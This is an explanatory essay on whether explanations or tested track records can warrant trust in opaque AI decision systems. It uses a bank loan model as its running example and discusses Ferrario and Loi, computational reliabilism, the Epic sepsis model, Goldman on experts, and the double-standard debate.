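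An explanation of the model's reasoning could still make the officer suspicious. He might learn that the model counts any month without a payslip as a month without income, which would explain why it fails for the self-employed. That would be a good reason to ignore its answers about them but not to reverse those answers, since reversing them helps only if more than half are wrong. He would also have to keep track of changes to the model. If the vendor repaired it so that it judged 450 of the self-employed correctly, an officer who kept reversing its answers about them would get those 450 wrong and be back at 50 percent accuracy overall.

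### The objection that the model is no better

Ferrario and Loi object that knowing when an algorithm is right does not make the algorithm more reliable. The model in the example gives the same 1,000 answers before and after the explanation, and half of them are wrong. All 400 extra correct decisions come from the officer's reversals, so it is unclear why the explanation would be a reason to trust the *model*.

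They combine this point with an account of trust as reduced monitoring. Ferrario later proposed a similar account that measures trust by how much people check, rather than treating it as all-or-nothing. In their account, a person who relies on a system without checking it, and without any belief about its trustworthiness, has simple trust. A person who believes the system is trustworthy has reflective trust, even while checking everything. Paradigmatic trust requires both the belief and the lack of checking. An explanation therefore fosters trust only if it helps justify the belief that the system is trustworthy and, through that belief, leads the person to check less.

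Ferrario and Loi illustrate the possibilities with four physicians who use a medical AI:

| Physician | Justified and warranted belief that the AI is trustworthy | Checking | Kind of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and technology-savvy | Yes | Little | Paradigmatic, justified and warranted |
| Careful | Yes | A lot | Reflective only |
| Naive enthusiast | No | Little | Simple, or paradigmatic but unwarranted |
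| Sceptic | No | A lot | Very low or none |

The trained physician has used the AI many times, knows the kinds of mistakes it makes, and has discussed it in depth with its engineers. The careful physician finds it useful as long as someone skilled catches its obvious errors. The enthusiast has heard colleagues praise it, or finds it easy to use. The sceptic started the job a few days ago and has never used it, so he has good reason to check.

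To foster trust in the AI itself, an explanation would have to make a physician more like the trained one, and Ferrario and Loi doubt that it can. An explanation shows how the system reached an output, not how often its outputs are right. When explanations prevent mistakes, they do so by helping the user examine suspicious outputs, which increases monitoring. The officer who decides for each applicant whether to follow or reverse the model resembles the careful physician.

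They consider a patient who learns that developers used explanations to find and fix an AI's errors before any hospital installed it. In their view, her reason to trust the AI is the improved system's reliability, which testers can measure without explanations. They think it is a mistake to regard an explainable model that has been tested only a few times as safer than an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases.

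Explanations may do more for trust in what Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad, meaning the model and its user as one unit, than for trust in the AI alone. Suppose a dermatologist and an AI disagree about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancerous. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. Then an explanation highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, and they are nowhere near the lesion, so he goes with his own diagnosis. The AI is no more reliable than before, but the patient has a reason to trust the dermatologist and the AI together. Ferrario and Loi accept the odd-sounding consequence that the public can trust AI only if it can trust some users not to trust AI completely.

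In the loan example, the person who trusts is now the applicant, not the officer. She depends on the officer and the model, which together are right 90 percent of the time. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, similarly holds that making algorithms explicable serves the warranted trust of the people who receive decisions, and that it has a separate purpose of supporting the autonomy of the people who make them.

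The case for trusting the dyad of physician and AI is weaker than the case against trusting the model. Ferrario and Loi admit that data on how well particular physicians do with an AI is scarce, and that hospitals are unlikely to show it to patients. They therefore propose using explainability as a proxy for the dyad's reliability, which works only if explanations help users catch errors. The dermatologist could just as easily reject a correct diagnosis because its explanation looked strange. Ferrario and Loi argue that it is plausible that explanations help, and they call for experiments to measure the benefit.

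### If trust does not mean less monitoring

The objection claims that an explanation doesn't change how reliable the model is, and that an officer who checks more therefore trusts less. The first claim is true on any account of trust, but the second is much easier to dispute.

Gordon's *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust* (2022) distinguishes two versions of the idea that monitoring conflicts with trust. On the strong version, a person who monitors someone doing a task is not trusting them with it at that moment. On the moderate version, monitoring reduces trust over time. Gordon's simplest counterexample to the moderate version is a case where you trust a reliable relative with a job and happen to be unable to avoid watching them do it. Because you have no suspicions, watching them doesn't reduce your trust.

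Monitoring can even build trust. In Gordon's main example, Alice finds out that her partner Sam has had an affair. Therapists often support a period in which the betrayed partner can check the other's phone or receipts, because a promise is weak evidence after a betrayal. The checks give Alice evidence that the affair is over, and she gradually makes fewer of them. Gordon also imagines a new CIA officer whose experienced colleague shadows her until she has shown she is competent.

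These examples count against the moderate version, but the strong version could still hold if Alice stops trusting Sam, checks on him, and trusts him again only after she stops checking. Gordon finds it at least as plausible that she trusts him a little throughout, which is partly why she checks on him instead of leaving. If so, trust and monitoring can coexist. This is more plausible because Alice is checking in order to restore trust, unlike parents who simply watch the babysitter over a video link.

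Like the CIA officer's colleague, a bank that has officers check a new model's scores for six months is checking to find out when it can stop. Ferrario and Loi anticipate this reply. They say that checking today cannot raise today's trust, and that explanations can raise future trust only if they lead to a more reliable model, which independent tests would have to confirm.

The loan example suggests that this is too strict. Once the officer knows the pattern, he can stop checking the model's answers about salaried applicants, even though the model itself has not improved. He now trusts it with a narrower contract, which it could already fulfill 90 percent of the time. Ferrario and Loi could fairly reply that the test results, not an explanation of the model's reasoning, justify this trust. Ferrario has since proposed an experiment on the question that would compare, over repeated use, a standard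 system with one that offers counterfactual explanations.

Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, trust involves a belief about the model and an acceptance of risk, whether or not the person monitors the model. The officer can therefore trust the model more about salaried applicants and still glance at each file. The claim about checking then fails, and an explanation can increase his trust in the model. That trust is warranted if he would lose it after learning that the model had become worse for salaried applicants.

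Jacovi and colleagues go further and hold that explanations can make the model itself more trustworthy, because a model fails to meet some contracts if the signs of its mistakes are hidden. This is true if the contract requires those signs to be visible. But Ferrario and Loi argue that it begs the question to write explainability into the contract and then conclude that explanations make a model trustworthy. Explanations also don't change how well the model by itself meets the contract that matters most to the applicant, which is to get her case right.

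Some tension between trust and explanations remains even if we drop the idea that trust means less monitoring. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* adopts Nguyen's view of trust as an unquestioning attitude and concludes that users cannot both trust a system in this sense and study its explanations critically. An officer who comes to trust the model this way will stop reading its explanations carefully, so the explanations will no longer protect anyone from the model's mistakes. One suggested remedy is to have different people hold the two attitudes. A bank could have its officers follow the scores and a separate reviewer question the scores, but the applicant would then have to trust the reviewer too.

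A person may also trust and distrust the same system. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) treats trust and distrust as separate things to measure and recommends trust with a healthy amount of distrust, which should lead users to monitor the system while still using it. Separate measures describe the officer better than a single level of trust, since he trusts the model about salaried applicants and distrusts it about the self-employed. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) focuses more on how organisations use AI and considers distrust of questionable uses a precondition for meaningful trust. An applicant who objects to the bank's use of her personal data has this kind of distrust, and she may still have it even if she learns that the officer and the model are right 90 percent of the time.

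Her own trust in the officer and the model is unlikely to pass the manipulation test. If the officers stopped reversing the model's bad answers, their accuracy would fall from 90 percent to 50 percent, but she would still see the same branch and letterhead. Ferrario and Loi accept that a good reputation can justify public trust without making it warranted. They suggest that new institutions could audit AI-user dyads, though they wonder whether so much control is compatible with high public trust.

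## Can a tested record of accuracy warrant trust without an explanation?

Jacovi and colleagues call trust extrinsic when it is based on a model's performance rather than its reasoning. A bank that publishes test results instead of explanations is asking for this kind of trust. Whether people should give it depends on why good past results justify believing the next score, and on what counts as a good result.

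### Computational reliabilism

The most developed answer builds on process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a person is justified in believing something if the belief comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck, but if a reliable machine made it, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whether or not you know how the machine works.

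Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied reliabilism to computer simulations. A simulation has too many steps for anyone to check, so if justified belief required checking them all, nobody could justifiably believe the results. Under their alternative, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if the belief comes from a reliable simulation.

Durán and Formanek also add a requirement to Goldman's theory, which is that people who call a method reliable must give reasons for that claim. The standard theory doesn't require this, so a loan officer with an untested model that happened to be reliable would be justified in believing its scores. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons, and the last column applies them to a bank.

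| Source of reliability | What it involves | What a bank could show |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program computes what its designers intended, and comparing its results with the real world | The code passes its tests, and the scores match what past borrowers did |
| Robustness analysis | Checking whether differently built models agree | Several different models refuse mostly the same applicants |
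| History of successful and failed implementations | Using methods that have worked before and avoiding those that have failed | Other lenders have used this kind of model for years |
| Expert knowledge | Having people who know the field judge the design and the results | Experienced credit analysts have reviewed the inputs |

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation the stronger evidence. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. They don't offer a way to measure how much each source contributes.

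Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the theory to medical AI. They argued that if a system for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even though none of them can follow the calculation. They also argued that explanations can't replace reliability. A tool that explains an opaque model may explain it incorrectly, so somebody has to verify the tool, perhaps with another tool, and so on without end.

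In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) replies that this regress can stop. A counterfactual explanation, for example, correctly identifies a change that would alter the output, even if it leaves most of the model unexplained. The regress is also an odd objection for a reliabilist to raise, because somebody has to vouch for the validation tests too, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where that chain ends. The regress argument therefore gives the bank no reason to prefer test results to explanations.

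### Why accuracy is not enough for reliability

In the newest version of the theory, reliability is more than a track record. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines it as a propensity to give true outputs in most cases, and sorts the evidence for it into three types: technical performance, which includes accuracy; the program's connection to established science and expertise; and what happens when other people debate the program, test it and try to replicate its results.

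Durán's main example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 ID photos. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen photo of someone convicted or wanted above a randomly chosen photo of a non-criminal, was 0.954. Guessing would score 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that it had originally found a real pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing that a person is a criminal on the basis of the network's output. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection to what researchers know about either.

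Computational reliabilism, the best-known defence of trusting opaque systems, therefore does not treat tested accuracy as enough. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to separate from transparency, because one needs some idea of what a model uses to say that it lacks a scientific basis. This was easy with Wu and Zhang's network, which used only faces. But a loan model might combine 23 respectable inputs in a way that no credit analyst would accept, and test results would not reveal this. Durán and Jongsma call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that this is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency.

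Durán leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds another indicator, complementarity, meaning that a person and a system do better together than either does alone. To show this, a bank would have to test its officers and its model as a team.

### Aspirin and the decision to prescribe it

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019) that medicine already uses treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it works, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century though its mechanism remains uncertain. Relying on a theory has sometimes been more harmful than having none, because doctors adopted treatments that should have worked and later turned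 out to hurt patients. London concludes that people should judge algorithms as they judge drugs, by carefully testing whether they work.

Buijsman objects that aspirin is a treatment, not a decision. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still explain why she prescribed it, for instance because it helped patients with similar symptoms. A model that refuses loans is making the decision, as the doctor does. The objection is good against a bank that lets the model decide, but weaker against one whose loan officer treats the score as one piece of evidence and can give reasons for the decision himself.

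Véliz and colleagues raise a different problem with the comparison to aspirin. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same, but people choose how algorithms work, and many algorithms change as they receive new data. Last year's test may therefore be about a model that the bank no longer uses.

Scott Robbins, in *A misdirected principle with a catch* (2019), also holds that the demand for explanation applies to decisions. People don't have to explain a craving for Chinese food, but they owe an explanation for hitting someone, because that affects somebody else. Likewise, nobody was troubled that the Go-playing program AlphaGo could not explain its moves. Being refused a loan matters much more, so on this view the applicant is owed an explanation of the refusal even if nobody has to explain the model in general.

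Robbins then argues that explainable machine learning would be useless for such decisions. An explanation helps only if someone can tell which considerations are acceptable. But if people already know which ones are acceptable, they could write them into an ordinary program and wouldn't need machine learning.

The catch is less serious than it looks because, as Buijsman points out, people can often recognise a good reason without being able to write a rule. We can tell whether someone has identified a cat on the right basis, but nobody has defined a cat precisely enough for a program. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) add in *Justifiability and AI* that people may know which considerations are acceptable but not how much weight each should get. A law school could agree to consider only college grades and an admission test and still use machine learning to find the best way to combine them,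 and a bank could do the same with income and debt.

### From the average to one applicant

Baron (2025) argued in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that some kinds of trust require explainability, but that people should not place those kinds of trust in AI. In Baron's view, the appropriate kinds can need only a sound inductive basis, meaning past cases that support a prediction about the next one. Ning Fan replied that opacity rules out trust altogether, and Robertson (2025) defended Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability*. Even if Baron and Robertson are right, it is often hard to tell whether the inductive basis is sound.

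An overall record can hide large differences between groups, as with the model that did well on salaried applicants and badly on the self-employed. Every applicant also belongs to many groups, and the model may have a different record for each. Epistemologists call this the generality problem for reliabilism. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types, some more reliable than others, and reliabilists have to specify which type determines whether the belief is justified.

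The bank can measure the model's accuracy within narrower groups of applicants, but with fewer past cases the estimate is less certain. For a model that was right about 720 of 1,000 past applicants, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 69 to 75 percent. If only ten past applicants closely resembled the new one and the model was right about seven, the interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent. An explanation might show the officer that the average is a poor guide because something about this applicant is unusual, such as an income that the model has misread, though it wouldn't supply the missing cases.

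When the officer and the model disagree, computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that the theory cannot yet resolve such disagreements. The bank would need to know how reliable the officer is on similar applications, and it may have no record of that.

### Records that expire or do not travel

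Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that assesses how serious a patient's cancer is. Cancers tend to be worse in one postcode because of a toxic factory nearby, and the algorithm learns this pattern. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm continues to rate patients from that postcode as severe cases. A loan model trained on borrowers in a boom could fail in the same way in a recession.

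A record of accuracy in one place may not apply in another. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, although Durán notes that reports called many claims about it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

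The Epic sepsis model was less accurate in an external test than its developer had reported. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold hospitals the model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis.

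In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. A later Michigan study of the original model helps explain why its figures looked so good. Fahad Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024 that it scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it was most accurate when they had the least need for a warning.

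An explanation showing that the model relied on the doctors' own orders could have raised this suspicion earlier. But independent tests with the right time cut-off were needed to show how accurate the model was without those signs. The case is a stronger argument against trusting a developer's own record of accuracy than against trusting such records in general.

### What a good record leaves out

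Some mistakes never enter the record. Véliz and colleagues point out that if surgeons remove a tumour that would never have become dangerous, it is hard to notice that the operation was unnecessary. They think only randomised trials can reveal this. Lenders have the same problem, since a bank learns whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it refused would have. To find out, it could lend to a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse, and accept some losses.

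A record also can't show that the bank was right to predict this outcome or to act on the prediction as it did. Durán and Jongsma accept that justified belief in a result does not by itself justify acting on it. In one of their examples, an algorithm correctly finds that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. For safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait because the drugs have side effects. More accurate predictions wouldn't settle which doctors are right, or how high an applicant's risk of default must be before a bank should refuse her a loan.

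Opaque systems can hide value judgments. Véliz and colleagues describe a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy, perhaps because it gives more weight to longer life than to freedom from pain. If the patient can't discover this, she can't object that she would weigh them differently.

### When explanation fails between honest people

So far, explanations seem worth having alongside test results. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that explanation is sometimes impossible, even when everyone involved is rational and honest and wants it to succeed.

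In their mathematical model, the explainer knows a network of *N* concepts, and the listener already knows *K* of them. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a concept that the listener knows and connect the new one to it. The explainer doesn't know which concepts are shared and has to try them one at a time. Truong and colleagues make the task as easy as they can. Every concept connects directly to every other, communication is perfect, and the listener accepts any connection that starts from a familiar concept. The expected number of attempts is then

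*N* / (*K* + 1).

If nine of the 300 concepts are shared, the explainer needs 30 attempts on average. It needs 150 if only one is shared and 10 if 29 are.

The two people don't know how much they share, and each failure suggests that it is less than they had hoped. If they begin by considering every possible amount of overlap equally likely, the first attempt has a 1 in 2 chance of success. After one failure the chance drops to 1 in 3, then to 1 in 4, and so on. (The paper's formula for the second attempt contains a small algebraic slip and gives slightly less than 1 in 3, which doesn't affect the argument.)

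Suppose they gain 100 points from a successful explanation and lose 15 for each attempt. The fifth attempt has an expected benefit of 100/6, or about 17 points, so it is worth making. The sixth has an expected benefit of 100/7, or about 14 points, so they should stop after five failures. If they actually share nine of the 300 concepts, they will give up about 86 percent of the time, even though an explanation was available.

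People who start out confident that they have a certain amount in common will rationally keep looking for common ground longer. Greater expertise can make explaining harder, because an explainer who knows more has to search through more concepts to find the same overlap. Truong and colleagues infer that users of a sophisticated AI system will sometimes have to choose between rejecting a valuable output and accepting it on trust.

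The result is less general than the title suggests. In the model, the explainer learns only whether each attempt at an explanation worked, whereas a real loan applicant can say "I know what a credit limit is, but what is utilisation?" and save the explainer a lot of searching. Most reasons for refusing a loan also involve familiar things like debts and late payments. The model fits an engineer explaining a learning algorithm to a doctor in a ten-minute consultation much better than it fits a lender explaining a refusal.

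It also shows only that an explanation may be unavailable, not that trust would then be warranted. Truong and colleagues themselves call trust an inferior substitute, because people who accept a result without understanding it can't adapt it or apply it on their own. They worry that people will trust large language models because of fluent but spurious explanations, and recommend that developers build verifiable track records in particular fields.

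### Reliable and justifiable, but not understood

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a reliable model that nobody understands, as long as its decisions are justifiable. Their argument depends on distinguishing motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. John, for example, gives blood to find out whether he has caught a disease, because he can't be bothered to go to his doctor. His reason explains the action but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

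Babic and colleagues think that applicants need normative reasons. They draw a comparison with American appeals courts, which review whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and don't usually investigate what really moved the judge. People would have to justify an automated decision with moral arguments about who benefits, who is harmed and whether the process is fair. Babic and colleagues think this matters for loan decisions, among others.

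In their view, understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it works because they trust the trials and the regulators behind it. But a system for allocating donor organs could be simple, transparent and fair in every way except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood this system would trust it less.

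The sports car example shows that understanding a model doesn't always increase trust in it, but also why understanding is valuable. If the same rule were hidden in an opaque model, patients might continue to trust the model. An auditor could discover the rule by comparing drivers of red sports cars with other patients, but only if the auditor thought to make that comparison.

Justifying a decision can also require knowing why the model made it. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The rule may still be justified if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the system fails to detect illness in Black patients. The hospital can't tell which is happening from the refusal rates alone, but doctors could find out by examining the patients.

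Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with appeals courts has a limit, since evidence that a judge took a bribe would matter however sound the written opinion was. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, used as a stand-in for race, and the bank then cites her debts to justify the refusal. Her debts might have been a good enough reason, but the model's decision was not based on them, so she has much the same complaint as someone who lost a case before a bribed judge. The bank could check for this without understanding the whole model, by changing the postcode on her application and running it again.

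## How do the grounds for trusting an expert and an algorithm differ?

People also trust human experts whose reasoning they can't check. An applicant who asks a mortgage adviser whether she could keep up the payments on a loan can hardly check the answer any better than she could check a score from the bank's network. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that believing the expert can still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if she could never follow them herself. Hardwig believed in relativity, for example, although he had struggled with freshman calculus. He thought that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

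Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper whose 99 authors measured 300,000 events in a particle detector to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many contributors to such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig requires a chain of trust like this to end with someone who has the evidence for the claim. The adviser can say what in the applicant's accounts reassured him. If the network gives her a bad score, she can ask the loan officer, who can ask the vendor, but the chain may not end with anyone who knows why she got it. The vendor may only know how often the network's scores have turned out to be right.

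Hardwig holds that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert show only that the expert knows what he is talking about, and are not evidence for the claim itself. Almassi rejects this part of the theory in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, and ordinary cases seem to support him. A patient whose doctor says that a mole is cancerous has more reason to expect cancer than she had before. If the doctor's statement is evidence, a score from a well-tested network can be evidence too, even if nobody can give the reasons behind it.

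### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Hardwig thought that a layperson's questions would expose only the more obvious quacks. Goldman (2001), whose reliabilism inspired the defence of trusting opaque systems on their record, was more hopeful. In *Experts*, he asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. Suppose the mortgage adviser tells the applicant that she will have no trouble repaying, but the network classes her as a bad risk. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records.

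Arguments can help even a novice who can't judge whether they are sound. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman considers quick and smooth answers a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them too. An algorithm's counterpart to an argument is an explanation, but a list of feature attributions contains no replies to objections. A bank could add a language model that answers objections, perhaps very well. But an expert's replies are evidence for the verdict because the same knowledge produces both. If one system produces the score and another produces the defence, a good defence is little evidence that the score is right.

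An expert's credentials show that other experts judged him to have mastered the methods and basic facts of a field. Algorithms can be certified too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, distinguish accreditation, which looks at qualifications or a certificate issued before purchase, from performance-based auditing, which keeps checking whether a person or machine does the job. We can expect a qualified adviser to handle questions that were not in his exams, because expertise includes the ability to apply knowledge to new questions. A credit model's certificate is much weaker evidence of how it will handle applicants unlike those in the test. Human credentials can mislead too, and Goldman cites a critique by psychologist Robyn Dawes that casts doubt on the expertise of highly credentialed mental health professionals.

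Evidence about interests is often the easiest for a novice to find. Goldman cites a study which found that 38 percent of published reports on new cancer drugs with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The adviser may earn a commission if the applicant borrows. The network earns nothing, but the vendor wants to sell it and the bank wants to make money from it. The bank's interests can affect what the developers train the network to predict and where the bank sets the cutoff. The applicant therefore has to ask about the interests of people she will probably never meet.

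Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can use them because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Most people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone outside there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, nobody needs training in finance to see that a borrower has stopped paying.

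Algorithms do best on this kind of evidence. A bank can run a network on 10,000 old applications in an afternoon, before using it to make any decisions. Goldman notes that a juror has no opportunity to look up the records of rival expert witnesses, and the applicant may find it just as hard to learn how the adviser's past clients fared. But it takes a longer record to show that a loan score is reliable than to show skill at some other tasks, because someone who guesses whether borrowers will repay will often be right. A moon landing needs less of a record, since there are endlessly many ways to get it wrong and nobody succeeds by a lucky guess.

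### The same mistake at every bank

Of the kinds of evidence people use to judge experts, agreement with other experts is the most likely to mislead them about algorithms. Suppose two banks have refused an applicant. Whether she learns anything new from the second refusal depends on how the second bank reached its decision.

Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the applicant would default, and let *X* and *Y* be the events that the first and the second bank class her as a bad risk. The two verdicts together support *H* to the degree

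P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

The first fraction on the right is the support from the first bank alone. The second bank adds support only if the last fraction is greater than 1, meaning the second bank is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the second bank always copies the first, the last fraction is 1/1. If it copies the first 80 percent of the time, whether or not the first is right, the fraction is 0.8/0.8, and its agreement still adds nothing. Goldman compares such followers to a guru's disciples, whose number doesn't make the guru more credible.

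Suppose, using invented numbers, that one applicant in five would default, and that each bank's credit analyst flags 80 percent of those who would default and 20 percent of those who would repay. A flag from one analyst raises the probability that an applicant would default from 20 to 50 percent, and a flag from a second, independent analyst raises it to 80 percent. If the banks instead all use the same model on the same data, with the same error rates as an analyst, the probability stays at 50 percent no matter how many of them refuse the applicant.

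When banks share a model, its mistakes can also leave people who would repay a loan with nowhere to borrow. Suppose a town has five banks and 10,000 applicants who would all repay. If each bank has its own analyst, and each analyst independently makes the mistake of refusing 20 percent of the applicants, the chance that all five refuse the same person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. About three of the 10,000 can't borrow anywhere. If all five banks use one model with the same error rate, the same 2,000 people are refused everywhere. Each bank makes as many mistakes in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at average accuracy would see no difference.

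Real analysts aren't fully independent. Goldman points out that people in the same field very often share influences. Five analysts with the same prejudice against the self-employed would tend to refuse the same people. Banks with different models can also make similar mistakes if the models were trained on similar data, so agreement between models is good evidence only to the extent that they could have made mistakes independently. One advantage of a shared model is that if somebody finds a mistake, the developers can correct it once for every bank.

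### What experts and algorithms each offer

An adviser may have a professional duty to the applicant. If he is careless, she may be able to sue him, and he could lose his job. Zerilli and colleagues deny that this is a reason to demand more transparency from algorithms, because people need the threat of punishment to counteract motives that can lead them astray, and a machine has no such motives. This is a fair point about the network, but the people who build and buy it do have motives to be careless.

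Holding someone responsible also has a purpose besides deterrence. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine April, a Black woman whom an automated hiring system rejects, perhaps because of her race and gender. They compare her with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to blame. It seems unjust for April to be in the same position, since many people set up and used the system that harmed her. Yet the developers may have tested it carefully and been unable to foresee this result.

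A human expert can answer follow-up questions and notice that a case is unusual. Suppose the applicant's income fell last year because she was on parental leave, and she has a letter saying that she returns to full pay in May. A loan officer can read the letter and phone her employer. The network can't use the letter because it accepts only 23 fixed inputs. Scoring networks have this limitation, but not all algorithms do. A language model could read the letter and ask her about it, though the bank would still need to test whether it handled such cases well.

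The network has the advantage of consistency, because it gives the same application the same score every time. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks that a well-groomed young person has a better chance with a human credit checker than "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke". This is an opinion, not an experimental result, but grooming can't directly affect the score of a network that receives no information about it. Consistency is less useful to an applicant whom the network misjudges, because she will get the same score each time, whereas she may be able to see another officer if the first one dislikes her.

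The bank can also list every input to the network, whereas nobody can list everything that influenced an officer during an interview. An applicant who sees the network's inputs may spot a debt that she paid off years ago. The list alone won't reveal every kind of discrimination, but an auditor can use it to decide which inputs to vary.

### Is there a double standard?

In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that has a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that nobody holds people to this standard. They support a right to explanation but think that many proposals ask for the wrong kind. For example, to explain why Mary stays home on Saturday night, it is enough to say that she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons.

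They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to explain behaviour. One can use physics, or the design of the thing's parts, or beliefs and desires, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. People justify their decisions in the third way, and Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms need only offer something comparable, such as the weight of each factor or a change that would have altered the result. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in order to reject it. In slightly different words, it runs:

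1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.
3. Therefore that demand is a mistake.

The best-known evidence for the first premise comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, they asked shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12 percent chose the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect. In other experiments, people's explanations of their own behaviour resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons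 from common-sense theories about what causes what, and tend to be right only when the real cause is obvious.

This supports the first premise for some decisions more than others. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. An officer who refuses everyone with debts above a written limit probably knows why he refused a particular applicant, but one who refuses her because something about her seemed unreliable is more like the shoppers.

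The experiments don't support the second premise. If officers misreport their reasons, one could just as well conclude that banks should demand more from officers. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by arranging a choice in which nothing else differed, without relying on what anyone said. A bank can run this kind of test on a network thousands of times by changing one input and rerunning the application. It can't show an officer the same application twice and expect him to have forgotten the first time. The evidence is a reason to be equally suspicious of explanations from people and machines, but a bank can test a machine's explanations much more thoroughly.

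A loan officer's stated reasons can also be useful when they do not accurately describe how he decided, because they commit him to treating similar cases alike. If he says he refused an applicant because of her debts and then approves someone with the same debts and a similar income, she has grounds to complain. A list of feature attributions for an algorithm's decision creates the same commitment only if the bank is prepared to be held to it.

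Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue for a double standard. Their first argument uses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, in which 189 people died. The aircraft's software relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. To work out what the engineers should have done differently, one needs to know about the design. It isn't enough to say that the software "believed" the nose was too high.

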